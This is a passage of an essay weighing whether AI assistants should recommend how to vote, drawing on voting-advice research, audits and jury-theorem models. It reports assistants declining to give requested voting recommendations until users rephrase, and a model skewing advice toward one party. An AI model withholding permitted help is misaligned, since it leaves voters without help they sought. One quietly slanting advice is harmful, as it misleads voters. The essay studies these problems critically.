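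The review also has safeguards that an assistant lacks. Its panellists answer to no company, both campaigns can challenge a claim before the page is printed, and every voter gets the same text. An assistant would write its summary of the reservoir bond in seconds, and neither campaign could challenge it before the voter read it.

### How an answer without a verdict can still lean

The strongest evidence on selection comes from voting advice applications, because researchers can rerun them. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2009) took a large pool of statements from a Belgian application and simulated 500,000 different sets of 36. The choice of statements considerably affected which parties came out ahead, although every set used the same matching method and the same voters' opinions. If careful editors face this problem with 36 statements, an assistant that gives each side three arguments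 faces a worse one. The Yes side of the reservoir vote looks much stronger if its three arguments include the drought forecast rather than the new picnic area.

Even the layout of a neutral tool can matter. The makers of the Wahl-O-Mat recommended no party, but in 2019 a court in Cologne temporarily stopped the tool because users could compare themselves with at most eight parties at a time, which the court thought disadvantaged small parties. Volt, a small pan-European party, had brought the case.

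The order of the options has a measurable effect too. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998) studied elections in Ohio, where the order of names on the ballot varies from precinct to precinct. They found that in the races where order mattered, the candidate listed first gained about 2.5 percentage points on average. The effect of order in a chatbot's answer may be larger or smaller. The assistant can easily correct for it by putting Yes first for half of its users and No first for the other half. Any advantage should then roughly cancel across the town, though order would still affect individual residents.

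Framing is harder to randomise away. The bond's cost could be given as $48 million, $4,000 per household, or 63 cents a day in tax on a typical home. All three figures are accurate, but a campaigner would easily see which one helped their side. An assistant can give the total and the yearly cost together, but it can't include every comparison and keep the summary short.

Balance can also mislead readers when the facts favour one side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, sampled reports on global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Readers could easily have thought, wrongly, that scientists were evenly divided.

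OpenAI and Anthropic define balance differently. OpenAI wants the model to present the strongest arguments for each position but to give attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Anthropic stresses equal depth, which is easier to measure because a grader can compare two answers without knowing who is right. But a model could score well by treating a weak case and a strong one alike, which Anthropic presumably doesn't want, since it also asks for accuracy. OpenAI's definition is hard to apply when acceptance and evidence diverge. If 70% of the town believes the false story that the taps ran dry four years ago, the story has wide acceptance but no evidential support.

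A sensible assistant would separate questions of fact from questions of value. It should say that the taps did not run dry. It should present both sides fairly on whether a secure supply is worth $230 a year, because no document settles that. But many disputes mix the two kinds of question. Whether the present reservoir is likely to fail by 2040 is a factual question, but the answer is uncertain, and someone has to decide how much doubt to mention.

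A different objection concerns matching voters' views to a ballot option. If a resident says they care only about keeping taxes down, and the assistant replies that No fits their views better, calling this "information" seems evasive. Research on voting advice applications suggests that some people act on such results.

Someone who holds the middle position can accept this and still refuse to name the option. The assistant could explain how each option bears on what the resident said, and let the resident draw the conclusion. A Yes vote raises the tax, while a No vote avoids the rise but leaves the leaking pipes to be paid for some other way. For a resident with one priority, this is practically the same as naming the option that matches it. The difference matters more for someone who cares about taxes, droughts and the farmer's flooded field, because that resident still has to weigh them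 against each other.

### Whether approximate neutrality is enough

OpenAI's measurements suggest that perfect neutrality is out of reach. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity scored above zero.

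In the same test, the models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions but did worse on emotionally charged ones, and strongly liberal wording pulled them furthest from objectivity. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about election answers. The test also left out web search, which an assistant would need for almost any question about a local ballot. A model that gives balanced answers from memory can still repeat whatever the better-funded campaign has put online when it searches.

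Fisher and colleagues still suggest ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, an assistant can present the range of reasonable views or say that its answer leans to one side. Across a whole system, a developer can apply the same rules to every side and disclose how it built the model. Across the market, users can choose between assistants with different leanings. These options are a good reply to the claim that an assistant that can't be neutral might as well endorse a side. A referee can't be perfectly impartial either, but that is no reason for the referee to favor a team.

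It also helps that outsiders can measure how close models come to neutrality. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the models as leaning left. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant, so a fairly simple change moved the answers towards what people on both sides considered fair.

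A summary that both sides consider fair can still be inaccurate. If both campaigns in the reservoir town based their leaflets on the same outdated population forecast, a summary that repeated it could mislead the whole electorate. Oregon's panels reduce this risk by questioning independent experts before they write. An AI company could adopt part of this method by publishing its summary of each ballot measure a few weeks before the vote and inviting anyone, including both campaigns, to correct it. The retired pump operator could then point out that the old reservoir is silting up, and the assistant would tell the next resident who asked.

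## The case for giving a reasoned recommendation

A resident who has read a fair summary of the reservoir bond still has to decide whether to vote Yes or No. People who want assistants to help with that step point out that most residents who ask will vote anyway. Without help, they may go by a neighbour's opinion or the glossier leaflet. Few will study the bond documents, understandably, since that takes an evening and one vote almost never changes the result. On this view, an assistant's advice only has to be better than what these residents would otherwise rely on.

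### Checking what campaigns claim

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, develops this case in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026). Hall asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida. The model declined to recommend anyone, explained the election and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. Hall thinks this is a clear improvement on a year earlier, but he found the resulting comparison of candidates nearly useless. The model repeated candidates' claims, such as that they cared about affordability, without checking their voting records, their donors or whether economists thought their proposals would work.

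An assistant like that favors the campaign with the most appealing website. Hall expects parties to respond by flooding the web with pages written for AI models. Something similar may already be happening by accident in Japan, where Hall and Sho Miyazaki found models steering left-leaning voters towards the Communist Party, which runs a free online newspaper.

Hall proposes four principles for a better adviser:

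1. Take the user's values as declared. If a resident says low taxes matter most, the assistant shouldn't argue that drought matters more, or guess from their age what they really want.
2. Check candidates' claims independently. The assistant should compare promises with voting records and with evidence about the policies, and point out where they diverge.
3. Separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Whether a tax cut pays for itself is a factual question, and the assistant should give the best evidence even if the user won't like it. How to balance present costs against future benefits is for the user to decide.
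4. State uncertainty. In local races especially, the assistant should admit when it knows too little, and not fill the gap with a candidate's own talking points.

Together these describe a matched recommendation that includes a claim check. Suppose the resident of the reservoir town would pay up to $300 a year for a secure water supply. An assistant that trusted the No leaflet's figure of $400 would recommend No. One that found the true figure of about $230 in the repayment schedule would lean towards Yes, even though the resident's values are the same. The assistant should add that nobody has published the cost of mending the pipes, and that a cheap repair could change the answer.

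In this example, though, the voter is helped mostly by the claim check, and an assistant can correct the $400 figure without recommending anything. Hall's complaint is therefore strongest against models that repeat campaign claims, and weaker against the middle position at its best. The recommendation adds only the step from the corrected figure to the vote. That step is trivial when the voter has one priority and one number to consider, but much harder when the ballot has 30 races and candidates with mixed records.

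Checking records also brings back some of the bias that a neutral summary was supposed to keep out, because somebody has to decide which of a candidate's votes were about affordability. One of Hall's readers commented that most voters haven't thought through their views on every issue, so an adviser would have to ask them about their values. Its choice of questions would affect the result.

Hall discloses consulting income from Forum AI, a16z crypto and Meta, which makes its own assistant, and says the writing is independent of that work. Companies like Meta might welcome an argument that assistants should advise voters, but Hall's article mostly criticizes the advice that current models give.

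The blogger Scott Alexander tried something close to Hall's adviser before California's June 2026 primary. *Use AI This Election* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes how he gave Claude a short account of his politics and favourite writers, then asked for advice on each race. One item was Measure A, which would extend a tax of $48 a year per property to fund community colleges. Claude reported that the colleges' accreditor had put them on probation in 2020, and that a flooring company with contracts there had supplied about half of the Yes campaign's money. Claude ended with a "weak lean" towards Yes. Nobody had filed an official argument against the measure, so an assistant that only presented the two sides' claims would have had almost nothing to list for the No side.

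In ten races that Alexander found difficult, Claude recommended the candidate he eventually voted for in five and his second choice in three. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the test was informal, as Alexander says, and Claude's research had influenced the votes he graded it against. Claude also seems to have guessed from the word "liberal" that Alexander leaned Democratic, and it favoured Republicans less as a result, which Hall's first principle warns against. Alexander then asked Claude to set his views aside and give its own picks, which amounts to asking for endorsements. Claude changed four of its answers, and Alexander preferred three of the new ones.

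### Audits instead of a ban

Erikson shares most of the worries about voting advice from chatbots, including invented facts and advertisers' influence, but thinks Brazil's ban was the wrong remedy. A chatbot can answer at the user's level of knowledge, at any hour and without judgement, and a ban removes these benefits along with the bad advice.

Erikson instead wants governments to require AI companies to write policies on elections and voting advice, with limits on bias and inaccuracy. Independent auditors would examine those policies, related safeguards and the quality of the advice. A politically independent regulator could oversee the audits. Countries without a suitable regulator, such as Canada, could give universities or civil society groups the money and data to do the work, or make companies hire outside auditors, as the EU does under its Digital Services Act. Few voters would read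 an audit, but journalists would report the worst findings, and Erikson expects companies to fix faults faster than legislators could.

An auditor paid by the company has an obvious reason to be lenient. A harder problem is that an audit needs a standard for good advice, but Erikson also wants to avoid prescribing a "right" way to vote. An auditor can partly solve this for matched recommendations by comparing the assistant's choice with the one a published formula makes from the same stated views, but endorsements have no such benchmark.

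### What Gemini's advice would have done for German voters

The German experiment by Atkinson and Saproza amounts to an audit of this kind. Voters in their survey placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and rated each issue's importance to them from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers in batches of 20 voters, and the model named a party for each one.

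To judge the advice, they calculated a voter's congruence with each party:

$$C_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $z_{ij}$ is party $j$'s position and $w_i$ is how important the issue is to the voter. The party positions came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on similar scales. Perfect agreement scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. In this invented example, higher positions mean lower taxes, tighter immigration rules and putting growth before climate:

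| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Weighted distance from A | Party B | Weighted distance from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Climate | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | | | | 20 | | 23 |

Party A's congruence is −20 and Party B's is −23, so A fits better. If this person had voted for B and Gemini had recommended A, following the advice would have raised their congruence by 3 points. But the result is fragile. If the voter rated the importance of climate as 1 instead of 2, B would fit better, with −17 to A's −19.

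Just over half of the 6,022 voters would have gained congruence by following Gemini's recommendation. For just over a third, the recommended party was the one they had already voted for. Just over 12% would have lost congruence (just over 10% according to the paper's introduction). The average gain across all voters was 7.84 points, roughly what a voter would gain by choosing a party 1.5 steps closer on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for those with the least formal education than for those with the most.

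These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to make recommendations. But the score counts every departure from the closest party as a shortfall, whether the voter misunderstood the parties or understood them and chose on other grounds, such as trust in a candidate. People with little interest in politics may well choose on such grounds more often, so they might not see some of their larger "gain" as a gain.

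Atkinson and Saproza also compared Gemini with what they call the expert model, which picks the party with the highest congruence for each voter. The two chose the same party for just under 70% of people. Gemini advised 29% of the sample to vote for the AfD, against about 20% under the expert model and 15% who reported having voted for it. The extra recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-market FDP. Die Linke, on the far left, got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the expert model's, and most of the difference went to the centre-left SPD. Judged against the expert model, Gemini usually picked the right side of politics but often the wrong party.

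Gemini's 29% for the AfD is better evidence of a skew when compared with the expert model's 20% than with the survey's 15%, because real voters may have avoided the AfD for its reputation or hidden their vote from the survey. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because in a second run Gemini gave 85% of people the same party and the overall shares hardly changed. The cause is unclear. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to match voters who want strict immigration policy with the AfD instead.

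By this measure, the expert model can never do worse than Gemini, because it always picks the party with the highest score. A voting advice application with a good formula would have served these voters at least as well, without the skew. But the assistant may reach people who would never open one. A company could combine the two by having its assistant collect the user's views in conversation and then run a published formula on them.

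The experiment covers only three issues and leaves out much else that matters in a real choice, including the quality of candidates and tactical voting. A German party with less than 5% of the vote usually wins no seats, so a vote for the closest match can be wasted. The advice was also simulated. Nobody in the survey talked to Gemini, so nobody knows who would have followed its advice, and real users rarely state their views as six numbers.

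It also tested only one model. Liberties, a European civil liberties network, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). It gave ChatGPT and Gemini five sets of views, each designed to match one party in Hungary's 2026 election, and judged both unreliable. Liberties also complained that the chatbots' results weren't reproducible.

### Who loses when assistants fall silent

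A rule of silence would most hurt people who would ask an assistant and have no good substitute. Older people would lose little, since most Americans over 50 don't use chatbots, according to a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026). Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) suggests that younger voters and voters of colour would lose more. In its May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 21% of those under 35 were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, against 8% of those over 65. The share was also 21% among voters of colour, against 12% among white voters.

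But only 9% of people who were undecided about the congressional election expected to ask a chatbot, a smaller share than among committed Democrats or Republicans. That weakens the argument that chatbots' silence mainly hurts the least informed. The large gains that Atkinson and Saproza found for uninterested voters depend on those voters asking. Still, they may be more likely to ask a chatbot than to open a voter guide. People with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*.

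How much voters lose when an assistant withholds its opinion also depends on the contest. Several voters told NPR that they turn to chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. The New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor alone and filled in the whole ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent about an hour with Claude on a ballot, compared with perhaps 20 hours of research the time before. Withholding an opinion would hardly inconvenience someone choosing between two presidential candidates, but Siebelink and Powers would have to spend much more time on their ballots or guess.

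Recommendations are now a small part of what people get from assistants. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) examines data that Anthropic released on conversations from April and May. Only 3% of American political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. If assistants stopped recommending but kept explaining, most of these users would notice no change. However, the 3% is a poor measure of demand, because Claude avoids giving such recommendations and some people who wanted one presumably gave up.

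### Whether refusal sends people to worse sources

Critics of silence often add that voters who get a refusal will turn to a worse source. No published study seems to have followed voters after a refusal to check. The closest evidence is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 people judged a series of replies from an AI system. They liked correct answers best, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they could tell that the wrong answers were less accurate. A voter who feels the same way might well switch to a less careful chatbot that always answers. But the study excluded political questions and measured satisfaction, not what people did next.

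The voters in press reports mostly rephrased their question when an assistant wouldn't answer. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in a Georgia primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT didn't name one until Johnson told it to go by voting history, and then it suggested Brad Raffensperger. If this is typical, refusals mainly disadvantage people who don't think to ask again. But reporters are more likely to hear from people who got an answer than from those who gave up.

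Some of the alternatives to chatbots are also decent. In the Caucus AI poll, 68% of voters expected to use news articles to learn about candidates, 62% Google Search, 57% candidates' websites and 53% social media. Candidates' websites are the marketing that Hall wants an adviser to check, but a good newspaper may be better than any chatbot. AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) describes UK trials in which people learned about as much from search as from chatbots. The trials covered immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, so people don't lose much when an assistant sends them to a search engine on subjects like these.

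Search engines also have biases. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) put neutral queries, such as whom to vote for, to search engines and chatbots before the 2024 European and American elections. In Europe, the search results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more often than polls, past election results or media coverage would predict. The chatbots' answers were more balanced, though the researchers collected only 205 of them and still found some over-representation of the far right and the Greens. An assistant that tells voters to use a search engine may therefore not be sending them to a neutral source. The study doesn't show that search pushes people towards far-right parties, since a mention isn't a recommendation and many of the mentions were in news stories.

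For less familiar questions, the best comparison is between a chatbot and an official guide. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave 1,463 Californians either the state's guide to a 2024 ballot measure or a chatbot that drew only on that guide. Those with the chatbot did 18% better on detailed questions and were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. The two groups did equally well on basic questions, and a week later, without either tool, they scored the same. So an assistant that refuses to explain a ballot measure and points voters to the guide instead probably leaves them worse informed while they are deciding.

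But that chatbot only answered questions from an official document, so the experiment is stronger evidence against total silence than against withholding a verdict. The same is true of a study by Semra Sevi and colleagues, which Macdonald (2026) describes. Nearly 2,900 young Americans without a party talked to a deliberately neutral chatbot about the issues they cared about. Their understanding of where the parties stood on those issues improved by about 13 percentage points, and the conversations had little effect on how they meant to vote.

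Two experiments that Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran during the 2024 UK general election provide evidence that telling people which parties match their views adds something to the facts. People who saw their matches shifted their preferences towards those parties, and the matches affected how they voted. Supporters of recommendations can see this as a sign that voters find a match useful. It also means that a skew like Gemini's towards the AfD could affect vote totals.

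## When a shared adviser makes a group's decision worse or better

Good advice can make every voter more accurate and still make the group less accurate. Whether it does depends mainly on how many voters copy the adviser and how well the group would have done without it. Simple models can quantify both factors, as long as one option is better for the group and voters differ only in how well they can tell which. The reservoir vote meets these conditions if everyone in town would want the bond when the old reservoir was about to fail and no one would want it otherwise.

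### The jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, says that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes almost certainly right as their number grows. It assumes that there are two options, one of which is correct however the vote turns out. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one half, and one voter's being right tells you nothing about whether another is right. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is

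$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter is right 55% of the time, a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time and a group of 1,001 about 99.9%. Roughly 55% of the votes go to the correct option, and as the group grows, that share is less likely to fall below half by chance. For the same reason, if voters are slightly misled, so that each is right less than half the time, a large group is almost certainly wrong.

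Hardly anyone believes the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it untenable because real voters share evidence, which can mislead all of them together. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that people normally share evidence in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Adding a thousand jurors to a trial doesn't help if the only witness is lying. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

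The voters in the reservoir town were never fully independent, because they had read the same two leaflets before any of them opened an assistant. An assistant adds one more shared source, and the practical question is how it affects a majority that was already imperfect.

### A committee of five

Suppose the town has a water committee of five, each of whom is right 70% of the time. An adviser is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Without the adviser, the majority is right when three, four or five members are:

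- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five committee members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If all five instead copy an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the committee is also right 80% of the time. Copying the adviser makes each member ten percentage points more accurate but makes the committee almost four points less accurate.

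The loss comes from too many people copying, as the cases in between show:

| Members who copy the adviser | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 83.7% |
| 1 | 72% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 74% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 76% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 78% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 80% | 80.0% |

If one member copies the adviser, the committee does better, because an equally independent vote that is right 80% of the time replaces one that is right 70% of the time. Two copiers are still slightly better than none. With three, the adviser controls a majority, and the other two members' votes cannot change the result.

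The committee can do better still by counting the adviser as an extra vote with more weight than a member's. If the adviser and members are independent, the best weight for each is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of being right to its chance of being wrong. That gives ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 for the adviser and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 for a member, so the adviser's vote should count about 1.64 times as much as a member's. With these weights, the committee adopts the adviser's choice unless at least four of the five members oppose it.

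When the adviser is right, the committee goes wrong only if four or five members are mistaken, so it succeeds 96.9% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, the committee is saved only if four or five members are right, which happens 52.8% of the time. Overall:

$$0.8 \times 0.969 + 0.2 \times 0.528 = 0.881$$

So the same adviser can lower the committee's accuracy to 80% or raise it to about 88.1%, depending on how the members use it. They don't need to know exactly how accurate it is, because the four-out-of-five rule is the best one for any adviser that is right between 70% and about 93% of the time. The committee should overrule even an adviser that is right 98% of the time if all five members disagree with it.

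The members need to reach their own views first, for instance by writing down their votes before they see the advice. Otherwise the adviser will have influenced the five votes that are supposed to check it. The gain also shrinks if the adviser and the members all relied on the same outdated population forecast.

Copying an adviser would improve this committee's decisions only if the adviser were right more than 83.7% of the time, which is how often the committee's unaided majority is right. An adviser must be more accurate to improve on a larger group. The majority of fifteen members who are each right 70% of the time is right about 95% of the time, and few advisers are that good on a disputed question.

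### When a minority of followers decides an election

In a large electorate, a small share of followers is enough. Let a share f of voters copy one adviser while the rest vote independently, each right with probability p. If the adviser is wrong, the correct option gets votes only from the independent voters, so its share is (1 − f)p. It loses when that falls below one half, which happens once

$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

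| Accuracy of independent voters | Share of followers at which the adviser's mistake decides the result |
| --- | --- |
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |

A large electorate outvotes the adviser's mistakes until the share of voters who follow the adviser passes a threshold, above which the adviser's answer decides the result. If independent voters are each right 55% of the time and the adviser is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 9.1%. Passing it takes the electorate from almost certainly right to right 80% of the time. Between 5% and 10% of voters seem to ask assistants for help with the choice, which is close to the threshold, though they won't all copy the same answer.

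If p is instead 45%, perhaps because the No leaflet's false figure of $400 a year has misled slightly more than half the town, the majority is almost certainly wrong without an adviser. When there is an adviser and it is right, the correct option gets f + 0.45(1 − f) of the vote, which passes one half when f passes the same 9.1%. With more than that share of voters following it, an adviser with 80% accuracy takes this electorate from nearly always wrong to right four times out of five.

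MS2Discovery's *The Dark Side of the Vote* describes a laboratory study in which groups with biased voters could make worse choices than individuals acting alone. Telling people which options were popular helped when only a minority was biased, but hurt when a majority was.

Nobody knows in advance whether a given vote is a 55% case or a 45% case. Suppose the public evidence points the right way in 70% of votes and the wrong way in the rest. A large independent electorate then gets 70% of its decisions right, so following the adviser that is right 80% of the time is an improvement. If the evidence points the right way in 90% of votes, following the same adviser makes decisions worse. For a large electorate, the adviser's accuracy should therefore be compared mainly with how often the public evidence is sound, rather than with a single voter's accuracy. An assistant that learned from that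 same evidence may have little advantage.

### What the opinion-leader models add

Researchers were studying this set-up long before chatbots. In 1989, Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong added an "opinion leader" to the jury theorem, whose choice each voter copies with some fixed probability. Their leader was exactly as accurate as the voters. Kai Spiekermann and Robert Goodin (2012) allowed the leader to be better or worse, and worked out the rate of copying at which the theorem's conclusion stops holding.

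*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) connects these models to ordinary statistics. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two voters' being right is the square of the rate at which they follow the leader. At the 9.1% threshold, that correlation is only about 0.008. A researcher comparing pairs of voters would barely notice it, yet in a large enough electorate it is enough for the leader to decide the result. This is one reason to be wary of the reassurance that an assistant only slightly influences any one person.

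Karge also gives a threshold for ballots with more than two options. If the share of independent voters who choose the best option exceeds the share who choose the next best by d, a large electorate is safe as long as the share of followers stays below d/(1 + d). With two options, this is the formula above. In a crowded primary where 34% of independent voters would pick the best candidate and 28% the runner-up, d is 0.06 and the threshold is 5.7%. Voters say they most want an assistant's help with long ballots that have many candidates.

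The philosopher David Estlund took a more favourable view of deference in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994). He argued that voters can share a common influence and still be independent in the sense the theorem requires, and that under certain conditions deferring to leaders makes both the group and its members more accurate. An adviser that helps people judge for themselves fits this argument best. If an assistant teaches residents to read the repayment schedule, and this raises independent voters' accuracy from 55% to 60%, the share of followers the town can tolerate rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

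Having more than one adviser also helps. Suppose 15% of voters follow assistants that are each right 80% of the time, and the other voters are each right 55% of the time. If the 15% all follow the same assistant, the electorate is right 80% of the time. If they split evenly among three assistants whose mistakes are unrelated, two wrong assistants don't sway enough votes to change the result. The electorate is then wrong only when all three are, so it is right 99.2% of the time. The 99.2% figure doesn't hold if the three tend to make the same mistakes.

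*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) examines several advisers from the perspective of the person consulting them. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Disagreement among the assistants a voter consults therefore doesn't make their advice worthless. When advisers share errors, they are more often unanimously wrong, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

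### How an information cascade starts

A group can lose nearly all its private information even without an adviser to copy, if people copy one another in an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch built the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In a version with lawn signs, residents put up signs for Yes or No, one after another. Each has some private information that points to the correct option 60% of the time, and can see the earlier signs but not the reasons behind them.

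1. Priya goes first. She has only her own information, so her sign shows what it was.
2. Tom sees a Yes sign on Priya's lawn. If his information also favours Yes, he puts up a Yes sign. If it favours No, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Lena sees two Yes signs. Even if her own information favours No, Yes is still slightly more likely to be correct (about 53%), because Tom probably had information for Yes too. She puts up a Yes sign whatever she knows.
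4. Lena's sign therefore tells the next resident nothing. That resident is in the same position as Lena was and does the same, and so does everybody after that.

If Priya's and Tom's signs differ, they cancel out and Lena starts afresh, as Priya did.

After two residents, the chance of two correct signs is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48. The chance of two wrong ones is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.28. In the remaining 24% of cases the process begins again with the same odds, so the cascade that eventually forms is right with probability

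$$\frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.28} \approx 0.63$$

If a thousand residents pooled what they knew, they would almost certainly get the answer right. If they sensibly copy each other instead, their chance of being right is 63%, barely better than Priya's alone. Residents in the model copy because it is their best choice, not because they are foolish or conformist. But a resident who copies gives the others no new information.

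Abhijit Banerjee reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) with unlimited options instead of two. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes his model, in which people choose a point on a line and only the exact right point earns a reward. Some people have no information, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, without knowing which. Choosing a point near someone else's makes little sense, because theirs may be exactly right and a nearby one almost certainly isn't. People therefore copy exactly or not at all, so many can end up choosing the same wrong point.

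A public adviser can make a cascade worse. Suppose an adviser that is right 61% of the time speaks before Priya. Because it is slightly better informed than any resident, everyone follows it from the start, and later residents are right 61% of the time, down from 63%. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that this hazard is general, because better public information leads people to stop using their private information sooner. An adviser that is accurate enough still helps, which in this example means being right more than 63% of the time.

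An assistant is in a much better position to help when it corrects a claim the whole town is already repeating than when it speaks before anyone has thought about the bond. Once a cascade has formed, new signs carry no information, so a public adviser can't make them less informative. The 1992 paper proves that everyone in a cascade should welcome public information, and that even a weak piece of it can break the cascade. When private information is right 75% of the time, a cascade is right in 81% of cases. That rises to 98% if outsiders release new, equally accurate public information about ten times in a thousand decisions.

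People who act on their own information help everyone else in the group. If every resident in Tom's position followed their own information when in doubt, instead of tossing a coin, the cascade would be right 69% of the time. The 2021 survey also covers models in which a few people never see what others do. These people make more mistakes than their neighbours, but their choices keep giving the others new information, so the group can eventually find the right answer. Groups fail to learn when very many people get all their social information from the same few sources, which fairly describes an electorate that relies on two or three assistants.

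### Secret ballots and shared sources

A secret ballot in which everyone votes at once prevents the classic cascade, because Lena can't copy Priya's and Tom's votes if she never sees them. Lawn signs, opinion polls and early primaries still allow some copying, but voters learn nothing from the votes themselves until the count.

Committees that vote aloud can also limit deference by having senior members vote last. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not defer to their elders. US Navy courts follow similar rules. A company board that wants an assistant's opinion could likewise hear it last, after the directors have given their own.

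Secrecy does much less to prevent errors that come from a shared adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes can be statistically dependent even when they don't influence each other. Two residents who have never met, and who vote in closed booths, can still make correlated errors if they asked the same assistant. The calculation with the 9.1% threshold doesn't involve people voting in sequence or watching each other, so its result would be the same under the strictest ballot secrecy.

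A shared adviser may be harder to notice than a cascade, because residents can't see how many of their neighbours asked the same chatbot. When a street fills up with Yes signs, they can see the signs and suspect that people are copying each other.

### Committees in the laboratory

The results so far rest on assumptions about how people copy. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) reports an experiment with real people. At the University of Edinburgh, committees of seven or fifteen voted on which of two boxes held a prize, and every member earned more if the majority was right. Each member got a private hint that was right 65% of the time. In some sessions, the whole committee also saw a shared hint that was right 70% of the time. The instructions called the shared hint "public information", never expert advice. Each committee made 60 decisions and saw the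 correct answer and the vote count after each one.

Members should have used the shared hint sparingly. If everyone in a committee of fifteen had voted by their private hint, the majority would have been right about 88.7% of the time. If all members follow the same strategy, the group is most accurate when those whose two hints conflict vote with the private one about 97% of the time.

Members of the large committees stuck with their own hint over the shared one 31% of the time. The majority sided with the shared hint in every decision, so these committees were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for committees of fifteen without the shared hint. Among committees of seven, those with the shared hint did slightly better (73.9% against 70.0%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The committees of seven without it also did worse than they could have, because members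 voted against their own hints fairly often.

Sixty rounds of feedback made almost no difference, probably because people underestimate how accurate a majority vote can be. In a paid quiz at the end, Kawamura and Vlaseros asked members of some of the large committees whether they would rather have a computer cast all fifteen votes by the private hints or by the shared one. Only 40% chose the private hints, although voting by them would have been right far more often. Members who understood this could do little about it, because most of the others were following the shared hint.

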